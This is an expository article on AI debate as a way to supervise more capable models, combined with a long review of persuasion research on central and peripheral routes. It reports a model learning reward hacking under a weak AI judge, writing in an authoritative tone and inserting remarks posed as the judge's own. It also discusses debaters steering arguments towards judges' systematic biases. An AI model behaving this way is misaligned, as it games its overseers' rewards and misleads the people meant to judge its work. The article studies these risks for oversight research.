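# Central and peripheral routes to persuasion when debate judges lack expertise

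## AI debate and the judge who knows less than the debaters

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Whether it works depends heavily on what persuades such a judge, and psychologists have long studied persuasion.

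### Why capable systems are hard to supervise

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour through feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Some developers have an AI model do the scoring instead. Both methods reward whatever the scorer approves of, which works as long as the scorer can tell good work from bad.

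In an example from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a model writes code, and the human judges cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. This is an instance of scalable oversight, the problem of how to reward a system correctly for work that people cannot efficiently judge.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed a similar effect in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* when they trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its only judge. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, which fell as the judge's approval rose. During training, the model began writing in an authoritative tone and inserting remarks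 written as if they came from the judge.

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by asking how much help a human supervisor needs. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. They cannot demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but they can recognize a good one. Some answers are harder still to supervise because their flaws are too subtle for a person to find. A second system could point out such a flaw, but it may be mistaken or lying, so the system that gave the answer needs a chance to reply, and the second system needs a chance to respond to that.

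### The rules of debate

In the original version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Suppose the question is whether a new encryption method is secure. Its designers have written a long proof in ordinary mathematical prose, with no version that a computer could check. The judge is intelligent but has no training in cryptography. Debater A says the method is secure. Debater B says it isn't, arguing that step 14 of the proof fails because it relies on a bound that step 9 establishes only for randomly chosen keys, and an attacker has had some influence over the key by then. A replies that step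 11 limits that influence enough for the bound to hold. B replies that this limit is too loose. A judge who believed whoever spoke last would change her mind three times during this exchange.

The judge's verdict then becomes the training reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had one model play both a solver and a critic who attacked the solution, and they sampled the judge's decision eight times for each exchange. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the system can answer the question directly, without a debate or judge. By then, many verdicts have shaped its answers. During training, debaters can learn to exploit a weakness that would otherwise lead a human judge to one bad decision.

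Experimenters have changed the rules in several ways. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose what to argue, and the two may even agree. Most later experiments assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), both debaters wrote at the same time for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. In a variant called interactive debate, the judge could also ask questions after each round. Michael and colleagues gave the judge more control. They mostly used human debaters, many from New York University's debate team. Their judges stated a probability for each answer at every turn and decided when to stop, with a small score penalty for each extra round.

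### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To find out what an opponent adds to debate, Michael and colleagues used a version of the procedure without one, which they called consultancy. A single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge questions it and then decides. The consultant is randomly assigned the right or wrong answer, and the judge does not know which. In the encryption case, she would hear arguments for only A or only B and would have to think of the objections herself. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's space per turn so that the judge could read as much argument per round as in a debate.

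Researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. A non-expert faces one expert she cannot trust, and the experimenters force the expert to mislead her half the time. In ordinary use, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, although nobody has instructed the model to mislead them half the time.

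That forced dishonesty makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who trusts the consultant will be right 50% of the time, however good the consultant is. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat consultancy on all their tasks, but conceded that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, similarly object that a consultant may have to defend an answer it would never have endorsed. They prefer open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. It also helps to measure how well the judge does alone. If she does as well alone as with debate, debate's lead over consultancy is weak evidence in its favour.

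### The assumption about truth

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater that lies will lose when its opponent refutes it, and will learn through training to stop. They hope that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They acknowledge that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

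How hard it is to refute a lie depends on the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. The judge's random errors need not ruin a debate, since they favour neither side in the long run. Systematic errors are worse because debaters can steer their arguments towards the places where a judge reliably goes wrong, as Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*

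In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) conclude that machine learning research alone cannot settle whether debate works with human judges. Debaters trained only to win are rewarded for truth only as far as the judge's verdicts reflect it, so someone has to find out how well people judge. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who can follow arguments she could not have invented, and who gives up a bias once someone points it out, reaches better answers than she could alone. But if she favors whatever confirms her views, the same training produces debaters that give her more of it. This suggests a threshold of judging ability, above which debate helps and below which it does harm. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition and do not claim to know whether people are above the threshold, which they allow could vary so much between questions that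 even strong judges would often fall short.

Language models in 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play all the parts, with two experts, one of them lying, arguing before a lay judge. Such an experiment can easily overstate how well debate works. Experts have more practice telling the truth than building a consistent falsehood, and a liar's hesitation or tone of voice may reveal the lie. Honesty would then win for reasons that would not apply to AI debaters. Whether debate works for AI depends on how a judge fares against the best liar that training could produce.

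Irving and Askell also tried debate informally. One debate, on theoretical computer science, was about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, which is roughly whether random coin flips help a computer solve problems quickly. A layperson who sat through the whole debate picked the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't realize this and so never corrected it. In a second debate, on quantum computing, the judge could ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest side, including several who saw only the finished transcript. Two debates among colleagues are not conclusive, and Irving and Askell do not offer them as data. But the first does show that an honest debater can be right about the subject and still lose by misjudging what the judge has understood.

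### Three ways to know less

Researchers use "the judge knows less" for at least three situations, and they call for different kinds of help.

The judge may simply lack a text that the debaters have. Michael and colleagues designed their experiment this way, with comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and a debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, which were highlighted to show the judge that the quotation was genuine. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was almost useless. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Such a judge reads and reasons as well as anyone, so the right quotation can let her assess the answers as well as the debaters can.

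Not knowing the field is a different handicap from not seeing the text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) hid no text from their judges. They asked non-experts to judge debates about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well, including mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. A quotation may not be enough for these judges, because they also need to know what the terms mean and which facts matter. A debater can explain this, and the judge can learn from the explanation but may have no independent way to check it.

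A judge may also have the whole text and every definition, take as long as she likes, and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Irving and Askell list "limited cognitive capacity" separately from "lack of domain knowledge" as a reason why people give wrong answers. Their examples of limited capacity include chess, Go and designing the best transit system for a city.

In the encryption debate, B can quote step 9 if the judge hasn't seen it, and explain what a bound is if she doesn't know. But suppose that whether step 11 rescues step 14 depends on how forty quantities constrain one another, and she loses track after six. B can then be correct, clear and patient, and still fail to help her see the answer for herself. Irving and colleagues hope that the debaters would narrow the dispute to one step she can check. How well debate works with such a judge depends largely on how often they can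 do this.

Most experiments with human judges have withheld from the judge a text that the debaters could read. In 2018 few AI systems could outthink a person, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information the judge lacked as a substitute for better reasoning. Khan and colleagues, who also hid the text, acknowledge that future models may surpass their supervisors in ways other than having read more. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call the restriction artificial because they expect the long-run gap to include mathematical and logical reasoning as well as factual knowledge. Both they and Elasky and colleagues therefore ran tests in which the judge was a weaker model that saw everything the debaters saw. This is closer to a gap in reasoning, but the judge is a model rather than a person. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues warn that their judge and debaters had similar architectures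 and training, and that a gap between people and superhuman AI may produce different kinds of failure.

Debaters who far surpass their judge will often leave her in the last of these positions. The encryption judge has read every statement twice and still cannot tell whether step 11 does what A says it does, and more time would not help. She notices that A sounds surer, writing in short, flat sentences and calling the step immediate, while B says that the bound "appears to fail in some cases". She has to name a winner, and her verdict will become a reward. Nothing she has understood about the proof favours either side. If she chooses A, what has persuaded her, and does it have anything to do with whether step 14 is valid?

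## Two routes to persuasion: the elaboration likelihood model

The best-known account of what sways someone in the encryption judge's position is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed from the late 1970s on. They were trying to make sense of decades of conflicting experiments that varied who delivers a message, how it is worded and who hears it. As Petty and Cacioppo (1986) recount in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, nearly every variable had increased persuasion in some studies, decreased it in others and made no difference in the rest. Even attaching an expert's name to a message sometimes made it less persuasive.

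Petty and Cacioppo proposed that a variable's effect depends on how much the audience thinks about the arguments, which they call elaboration. When people think about the arguments a lot, the arguments themselves determine whether they are persuaded, and persuasion takes the central route. When people think about them little, something easier to notice, such as the speaker's credentials, can determine the outcome instead. Such a feature is called a cue, and persuasion through cues is called the peripheral route.

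### From message to attitude

The model concerns attitudes, meaning how favourably someone regards a person, an object or a policy. A debate verdict is slightly different because it is a belief that one answer is correct. In most persuasion experiments, participants give opinions on questions that have no answer key.

Petty and Cacioppo set out the model in seven postulates, the first being that people want to hold correct attitudes. The effort people put into forming those attitudes varies greatly. If the US Treasury Secretary proposed a tax reform, one person might go to the library, consult tax lawyers and recalculate her own taxes under the new rules. Another might support the plan because she trusts the Secretary, and a third might reject it because it raises taxes.

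Which route a person takes depends first on motivation. People think harder about a message when the issue affects them or when they are responsible for the decision. Some people also enjoy effortful thought, a trait that Cacioppo and Petty called need for cognition and measured with a questionnaire. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris found in 1983 that argument strength mattered more to people who scored high on it. The questionnaire measures enjoyment rather than skill, so a judge could score very high and still have no skill in cryptography.

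The other condition is ability. Distraction or a hard-to-follow message reduces it, while prior knowledge of the topic increases it, and hearing the message again can too. Ability limits a person's thinking however motivated she is, so a judge who badly wants to evaluate step 11 may still be unable to.

A judge who has both the motivation and the ability to evaluate a message checks each argument against what she already knows and forms thoughts that were not in the message, some favourable to it and some not. Her attitude moves towards the message if the favourable thoughts predominate and she retains them, and away from it if the unfavourable ones predominate. If she lacks either motivation or ability, a peripheral cue may still shift her attitude, but without one it stays the same.

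A debate judge has less of a prior opinion to keep. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, most judges began close to 50% on each answer. A fairly weak cue could sway a judge who has to name a winner from that starting point.

Elaboration means thinking about the merits of an argument, which is different from thinking hard. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One knows the material and works out which answer fits it. The other doesn't, and tries "b" because "a" is seldom correct and "c" has already come up twice. He may be thinking quite hard, but about exams in general rather than the question. Similarly, a listener who concludes that a speaker must be sincere because he is arguing against his own interests has done some reasoning but still taken the peripheral route, because none of it concerned the merits of what the speaker said. The encryption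 judge could spend an hour working out which debater sounds evasive and be no closer to knowing whether the proof holds.

Petty and Cacioppo describe a continuum in how much thought a person gives to the arguments. At one end she gives them none, and at the other she examines every one and fits her conclusions into what she already believes. "Peripheral" and "central" describe what is typical towards each end. Their sixth postulate is that as motivation or ability falls, cues matter more and arguments matter less. Between the two ends both count, so a judge who understands the dispute over step 9 but gets lost at step 11 would presumably give some weight to B's point about step 9 and some to A's air of certainty.

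### One feature, several roles

In the elaboration likelihood model, the same feature can act as an argument or a cue, so the two cannot be listed separately. Petty and Cacioppo define an argument as any information that helps a person judge what she regards as the real merits of the case, and people differ about what those are. They imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows riders in mountain scenery above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. A smoker over fifty who worries about tar may read the reasons closely, while a teenage smoker who cares about looking tough may find the relevant information in the picture. For non-smokers, the same features may act as cues. Older non-smokers may like the brand more because of the scenery, and teenagers because twenty reasons seems like a lot.

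Petty and Cacioppo ran into this problem in a study of shampoo advertisements. They had expected attractive endorsers to sway only people with little interest in the product, but the endorsers' looks had the same effect on everyone. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) later suggested that the endorsers' hair may have served as evidence that the shampoo worked.

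A feature can also change how much people think. Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker found in 1981 that rhetorical questions made listeners think more about a message that did not concern them personally. When the message did concern them, and they would have been thinking about it anyway, the questions interfered with their thinking.

Finally, a feature can push thinking in one direction, which Petty and Cacioppo call biased processing. They contrast a couple choosing a mortgage, who want the best loan and don't care which bank offers it, with parents deciding whether their children are delinquents. The parents may think at least as hard, but one answer is painful, and they are likely to find reasons against it. Knowledge can have a similar effect, even in someone who doesn't prefer either answer, if most of what they know supports one side. Petty and Cacioppo add that even a person who is honestly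 trying to find the truth may not reach it.

A's confident tone in the encryption debate could therefore work in at least three ways. The judge might take it as a sign that A is right, read step 11 more charitably because of it, or decide that there is nothing left to check and stop thinking. Her verdict would be the same in each case, so a researcher who knew only that judges favour confident debaters could not tell which had happened.

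To test whether people are elaborating, experimenters write one message with strong arguments and another with weak ones, then compare how far each moves people. Only someone who has thought about the arguments should respond much to the difference. If both versions persuade equally well, people were probably not elaborating.

### Why the route matters later

The model grew out of an attempt to explain why some changes of mind last and others fade. Petty and Cacioppo's seventh postulate is that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and hold up better against counterarguments. They explain this mainly by memory. Someone who evaluates an argument repeatedly recalls what she knows about the subject, which strengthens the connections between those ideas and makes them easier to recall when someone attacks her view. Someone who relies on a speaker's reputation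 may draw on her knowledge of the subject only once, when she stores her conclusion. She may also be less confident in that conclusion because she knows she has not thought much about it.

The comparison assumes that two people heard the same message and changed their minds by the same amount. Repeating a cue can make up some of the difference, which is why advertisers and political campaigns keep doing it.

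In a debate, resistance to counterarguments matters most because the other side will reply. A judge who sided with debater A because A sounded confident has no reasons of her own to weigh against B's reply, and may switch as soon as B sounds more confident. But a lasting belief can still be false. The model implies that an honest debater will find it harder to change a judge's mind if the judge has carefully worked through a misleading argument and accepted it.

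### Credentials against arguments: the 1981 experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) reported the classic test of the two routes in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. Over headphones, they played 145 University of Missouri undergraduates a recorded speech arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The students believed they were rating the tape's broadcast quality for a campus radio station, and that the researchers wanted their opinions about the exam only because these might affect the ratings.

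The experiment varied three factors, each with two versions, in every combination (a 2×2×2 design). Half the students read that the changes under discussion would come the following year, when they would have to take the exam themselves (high involvement). The others read that the changes would come in ten years (low involvement). Half of each group was told that the speech came from a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, and half that a class at a local high school had written it. The same man read every version of the speech.

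The third difference was in the arguments. The strong speech used statistics and other data, such as a claim that exams of this kind had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak one used opinion and anecdote, such as a story about a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both speeches had eight arguments and were equally long.

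The researchers defined "strong" arguments by readers' reactions. They first tested a pool of arguments on other readers, then used those that evoked mostly favourable thoughts in the strong speech and those that evoked mostly counterarguments in the weak one. A fallacy that readers liked would therefore count as strong. Critics have since disputed how much experiments using this definition can show, and some attempts to replicate such results have failed.

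Afterwards the students rated the exam proposal. The researchers standardized the ratings, so zero is the overall average and one unit is one standard deviation. Eighteen students who had heard no speech averaged −0.18.

| When the change would come | Source of the speech | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year (high involvement) | Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year (high involvement) | High school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
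| In ten years (low involvement) | Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| In ten years (low involvement) | High school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

Among students who expected to face the exam themselves, strong arguments averaged about 0.63 across the two sources and weak ones −0.48, a difference of 1.1 units. The source made a difference of only 0.1, with averages across strong and weak arguments of 0.13 for the Commission and about 0.02 for the high school class.

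For students who would have graduated long before, the same calculation gives averages of 0.14 for strong arguments and about −0.20 for weak ones, a difference of 0.3. The Commission averaged about 0.33 and the high school class −0.38, so the difference between sources was now 0.7. Weak arguments attributed to the Commission scored higher (0.25) than strong arguments attributed to the high school class (−0.12), although a gap of that size between two groups could easily be due to chance.

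The pattern fits the model's predictions, but the evidence is not overwhelming. Each group had about 18 students, and the greater effect of credentials under low involvement only just reached statistical significance. Only the two groups of highly involved students who heard strong arguments differed reliably from the students who heard nothing. Where credentials had their largest effect, part of the difference came from students who liked the exam less after hearing weak arguments for it from teenagers.

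Arguments and credentials were also hard to separate, because the quality of the arguments affected how qualified the author seemed more than the credentials did. On an 11-point scale, students rated the author's qualifications at 6.8 when they believed that the Commission had prepared the report and at 5.7 when they believed that a high school class had. They rated the author at 7.6 when the arguments were strong and at 4.9 when they were weak. This suggests that an AI debater with no title or institution to cite can still seem like an expert if it argues well.

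Students recalled an average of 4.2 of the strong arguments and 3.2 of the weak ones, whether or not the exam would affect them, and those who remembered more did not agree more with the message. This fits Petty and Cacioppo's view that people respond to their own thoughts about a message. It also suggests caution about testing judges on their recall of a debate, since a judge could repeat both sides' points accurately without having evaluated any of them.

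Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found a similar pattern with 160 students and a magazine advertisement for a fictitious disposable razor. The involved students knew they would choose a razor to take home as a gift, while the others expected toothpaste. The strong version of the advertisement included a promise of twice as many close shaves as the nearest competitor, and the weak one mentioned that the razor floats. On a scale from −4 to 4, strong arguments raised the involved students' ratings by about 3.1 points, and endorsement by famous athletes made almost no difference. In the toothpaste group, strong arguments raised ratings by about 0.9 points and the athletes' endorsement raised them by 1.1. The endorsement improved what students thought of the razor but not their stated willingness to buy it, which gives some support to the claim that attitudes based on cues have less influence on behaviour.

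Both experiments varied motivation, and neither used a message that was hard to follow. In the exam study, pretest readers had found the two speeches equally easy to understand. Petty and colleagues attribute the result more to motivation than to ability, because students in both conditions knew the same amount about the issue. Any student who relied on the Commission's name could have evaluated the arguments by paying more attention, but the encryption judge is already paying attention.

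### When people cannot think about the arguments

The classic evidence on ability comes from Petty, Wells and Brock's *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976). Earlier experimenters had found that distracting people often made them easier to persuade, and there were two explanations. One was that distraction interrupts thinking, so people raise fewer objections. The other was that listening while distracted takes effort, which people justify to themselves by deciding the message was worth it.

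The two explanations make different predictions about a message with strong arguments. If people are justifying their effort, distraction should increase agreement with any message. If distraction interrupts thinking, it should increase agreement only with a message that people would otherwise have found fault with. A message that would have prompted favourable thoughts should lose support, because distraction interrupts those thoughts too.

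Petty, Wells and Brock had students listen to recorded messages about university tuition while keeping track of X's flashing on a screen. Some messages had strong arguments and others had weak ones. More frequent flashes made it harder to think about the message. Distraction increased agreement with the weak arguments and reduced agreement with the strong ones, as expected if distraction works by interrupting thought.

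For debate, the loss of support for strong arguments matters as much as the gain for weak ones. A judge who cannot think properly about what she hears becomes less responsive to the difference between a good case and a bad one, rather than easier to persuade of everything. That difference is the honest debater's main advantage. The comparison is limited, though, because the students could have evaluated the arguments perfectly well without the flashing X's, while the encryption judge would still lack the necessary knowledge of cryptography.

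Lack of knowledge is closer to the inexpert judge's problem. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) compared people who could recall a lot about an issue with people who could recall little. Those who could recall little found long messages more persuasive than short ones, apparently because they took length as a sign of a good case. Those who could recall a moderate amount behaved much like the best informed, which suggests that a judge may not need to be an expert to stop relying on length. But people arrive at an experiment with different amounts of knowledge, and those who know more about an issue probably differ in other ways too, such as how much they care about it.

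Petty and Cacioppo describe what should happen when motivation is high and ability is low. Such a person evaluates the arguments as far as she can and "may be forced to rely on shortcut inferences" for the rest. If she later gains the ability and still cares, she can return to the arguments and change her mind by the central route. They also briefly mention arguments that are compelling but too complex for the audience to understand fully, which they treat as a practical difficulty for persuaders. In AI debate, this is the main difficulty the method has to overcome, and the most direct evidence on it comes from experiments with mock jurors and complex testimony.

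### Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken arrived at a similar theory independently. She distinguished systematic processing, in which people work through the content of a message, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule learned from experience. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) gives the examples "experts know best" and "consensus implies correctness". People can apply these rules deliberately or without noticing.

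Chaiken (1980) reported the first tests in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. In one test, 183 students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised undergraduates or called them irresponsible and immature. He then gave two or six arguments for an unpopular position, either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to trimesters. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different one.

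Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and whether the administrator was likable made no reliable difference. Students who did not expect to discuss it changed their opinions more when the administrator was likable, and the number of arguments made no reliable difference. When Chaiken telephoned the students about ten days later, supposedly for a campus opinion survey, those who had expected to discuss the topic had largely kept their new opinions. Among those who had not expected to, the change produced by the likable administrator had shrunk from about 2.6 points to 1.7 on a 15-point scale.

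In the first experiment, Chaiken found each effect where she expected it, but neither the effect of likability nor the effect of the number of arguments differed significantly between the two groups of students. In a second experiment, 80 students at the University of Toronto read either one argument from a likable speaker or five from an unlikable one. Students whom the proposed change would not affect moved 4.7 points for the likable speaker and 2.2 for the unlikable one. Students whom it might affect moved 2.8 points for the likable speaker and 3.7 for the unlikable one, and this time the difference between the groups was significant.

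Petty and colleagues objected that a student can notice there are six arguments without thinking about any of them, so Chaiken's involved students might have swapped one cue for another. The 1981 experiment therefore kept the number of arguments fixed and varied their quality. The same objection applies to AI debates, because judges who prefer the debater who makes more points may be weighing the points or only counting them.

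One main difference between Chaiken's model and Petty and Cacioppo's is that Chaiken's allows heuristic and systematic processing to operate at the same time. Chaiken and Ledgerwood say that the two routes in the elaboration likelihood model, by contrast, exclude each other. That seems too strong, since Petty and Cacioppo describe a continuum on which cues lose influence gradually. But Chaiken did more to explain how the two kinds of processing combine.

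In 1994, Shelly Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran tested how a source's reputation and its arguments affect persuasion, using a description of a fictitious telephone answering machine, the XT-100. The description came either from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine known for product testing, or from a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart, and its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Students who thought that their opinion hardly mattered relied on the source. Those who thought it mattered a lot followed the arguments when these clearly contradicted the source's reputation. When the two agreed, both influenced their opinion. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source affected what these students thought about the machine itself, so the same description prompted more favourable thoughts when it came from *Consumer Reports*.

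The students with the ambiguous description were motivated, able and thinking about the content, and the cue influenced them anyway. Much of a debate looks ambiguous to a judge who cannot tell whether step 11 rescues the proof. If this result carries over, telling her to concentrate on the arguments will not eliminate the influence of A's confidence, because it may already be shaping how she reads them. Even if it influenced her verdict, she could sincerely give reasons that were all about the proof.

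Motivation can still make people more selective about the cues they use. In 1998, Peter Darke, Chaiken and colleagues told students that 80% of their fellow students either supported or opposed a new exam requirement, without giving any arguments. The figure came from a poll of either ten students or a thousand. Students whom the exam would affect gave more weight to the larger poll, while the others treated the two alike.

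The second difference concerns when people stop thinking. In Chaiken's model, a person wants a certain level of confidence before she settles on a judgment, and that level depends on how much is at stake. She tries to reach it with as little effort as possible. If a cue gives her enough confidence, she stops. Otherwise, she examines the arguments until she is confident enough or can go no further. Anything that raises the confidence she wants, or lowers the confidence she has, should make her think more.

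On this account, one debater can gain by making the judge feel sure too early, and the other by making her less sure. B's objection to the proof may be useful even before the judge understands it, if it stops her from accepting A's assurance and leads her to reexamine the disputed steps. Whether reexamining them helps depends on her ability. If she still cannot follow step 11, she will be less confident than before and no better informed, and she will still have to pick a winner.

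## How well the two-route account has held up

Most of the experiments behind the two-route account were small, some with fewer than 20 students in a group. Samples of that size can produce striking results by chance, so it matters whether other researchers get the same results with more people. Older disputes concern what Petty and Cacioppo meant by a strong argument and whether persuasion has two routes at all.

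### A larger test of need for cognition

In the 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris, students read strong or weak arguments for introducing a comprehensive exam at their university. The researchers invited only people who scored in the top or bottom third on the need-for-cognition questionnaire, which measures how much people enjoy effortful thought. Students rated the strong arguments as more convincing, and the gap was wider among high scorers.

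In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated a version of this experiment with 2,365 students at 20 sites in the United States and Canada, and retested nine other findings in the same session. Students again found strong arguments more convincing than weak ones, but need for cognition had no detectable effect on the size of that difference.

Both effects were far smaller than in 1983. The researchers measured them as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after setting aside what other factors explain. For the difference between strong and weak arguments, it fell from 0.59 to 0.033, or from about 2.4 standard deviations to about 0.4. For the extra effect of need for cognition, it fell from 0.17 to 0.00005, and the top of the 95% confidence interval was 0.002.

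Ebersole and colleagues considered a few explanations for the missing effect. To save time, they had measured need for cognition with six questions, which were less reliable than the original 34 (0.67 against 0.87). That should shrink the effect, but they thought it unlikely to disappear entirely in so large a sample. Their strong and weak arguments might also have differed too little for need for cognition to matter, but the sites with larger gaps between the two showed, if anything, less influence of need for cognition. Comparing only the top and bottom thirds, as in 1983, did not produce the effect either.

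Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016 that the retest had several possible limitations. Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of these in 2017 and found that need for cognition mattered under a revised procedure but not under the one from *Many Labs 3*.

In response, *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. Under the revised procedure, people who enjoyed thinking did respond more to the quality of the arguments. The effect (f² = 0.025) was roughly an eighth as large as the 1983 result, which comes to about 0.2 on the same scale. The study could not reproduce the revised procedure's advantage over the earlier one (p = 0.135), so it is unclear whether faults in *Many Labs 3* explain why the effect was missing there. Ebersole and colleagues still recommend the revised procedure for future work, with large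 samples.

The effect is probably real but small, so a developer who chose debate judges by their need for cognition would probably gain little. These retests also leave the main question about debate open, because neither varied a cue such as credentials or made the arguments harder for some people to follow.

The smaller gap between strong and weak arguments may matter more. An honest debater depends on judges noticing that its case is better, and the students in *Many Labs 3* distinguished only weakly between strong and weak arguments. The difference was not statistically significant at 11 of the 20 sites, about as many as expected for an effect of this size with some 120 students per site. Debate judges may find the difference easier to spot, because they see both sides together, while each student read only one set of arguments.

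### What makes an argument strong

The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected in 1990 to defining strong arguments by the favourable thoughts they evoke. He argued that this makes one of the model's central claims, that strong arguments persuade more than weak ones when people think hard, true by definition, and he compared the claim to the discovery that bachelors are unmarried. If people thought hard about two messages and the strong one persuaded them no more than the weak one, a researcher using this definition would conclude that something was wrong with the messages or with the attempt to make people think, rather than with the theory.

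The response to *Many Labs 3* partly fits this criticism, since Petty and Cacioppo looked for the fault in the procedure. But Luttrell, Petty and Xu then ran a test that could have counted against them. O'Keefe's objection also applies to only part of the model. The definition of a strong argument makes it almost inevitable that strong arguments do better when people think about them, but not that their advantage shrinks when people are distracted, or that credentials then count for more. Those predictions can fail, and the one about need for cognition did fail in 2016.

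A debate designer also has reason to worry about the definition, because readers can like an argument without checking whether its conclusion follows. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, separated two things that Petty and Cacioppo's messages had mixed together. These were argument strength in a narrow sense, meaning how likely the proposal is to have the claimed effect, and valence, meaning how desirable that effect would be. One of the strong arguments for the exam was that it leads to higher starting salaries, and one of the weak ones was that it makes students more anxious. A student can prefer the first without considering whether an exam would have either effect.

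Areni and Lutz had people rate the original arguments for valence and strength, and found that the "strong" and "weak" arguments differed only in valence. Taken at face value, this would mean that Petty and Cacioppo's involved students were responding to how attractive the promised benefits were, and that there was no real difference in reasoning for them to detect.

Renske van Enschot, Lettica Hustinx and Hans Hoeken checked this against an independent standard in *A Normative and Empirical Approach to Petty and Cacioppo's 'Strong' and 'Weak' Arguments* (2002). They took 18 of the original arguments and had two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, identify the type of reasoning in each. Each type has its own critical questions. One strong argument was that grades at Duke University had risen by 31% after it introduced the exam, against 8% at comparable universities, because students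 worked harder and staff taught better. One critical question for this type of explanation is whether something else could account for the rise, and the judges thought it could, since students might have stopped spending time on irrelevant subjects.

Even so, the strong arguments did much better overall. About 3% of the answers to the critical questions counted against them, compared with 25% for the weak arguments, and they scored higher on strength as well as valence. So Petty and Cacioppo's pretests had picked out arguments that were better by an outside standard, and the people in Areni and Lutz's experiment had missed a real difference in reasoning.

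Van Enschot and colleagues then tested whether readers would notice flaws in reasoning when nothing else differed. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read about a proposed oral exam that would raise grades, improve teaching and lead to better-paid jobs. Half read that their own university would introduce it the following year, and half that Leiden would do so in about ten years. Every version promised the same benefits, but in the weak versions the support for each was flawed. Readers were told that grades had risen at a university, but also that it had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The evidence that teachers had improved came from a teacher. The evidence about salaries came from a single hotel and catering school, not a university.

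The flaws made no significant difference to what students thought of the exam, even among those who expected to take it. With 15 readers per version, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in *Many Labs 3*. But only 2 of the 302 thoughts that students wrote down in three minutes mentioned any of the flaws. Some students may have noticed a flaw without writing it down, since the instructions asked for thoughts about the subject and not for criticism, but two mentions is still very few for flaws that the researchers considered easy to see.

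Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken later varied valence and strength separately in an experiment reported in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*. Texts were more persuasive when they described more desirable benefits, but not when they better supported the claim that the benefits would follow. Readers' involvement changed neither result. This also counts against the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that involved readers should respond more to argument quality.

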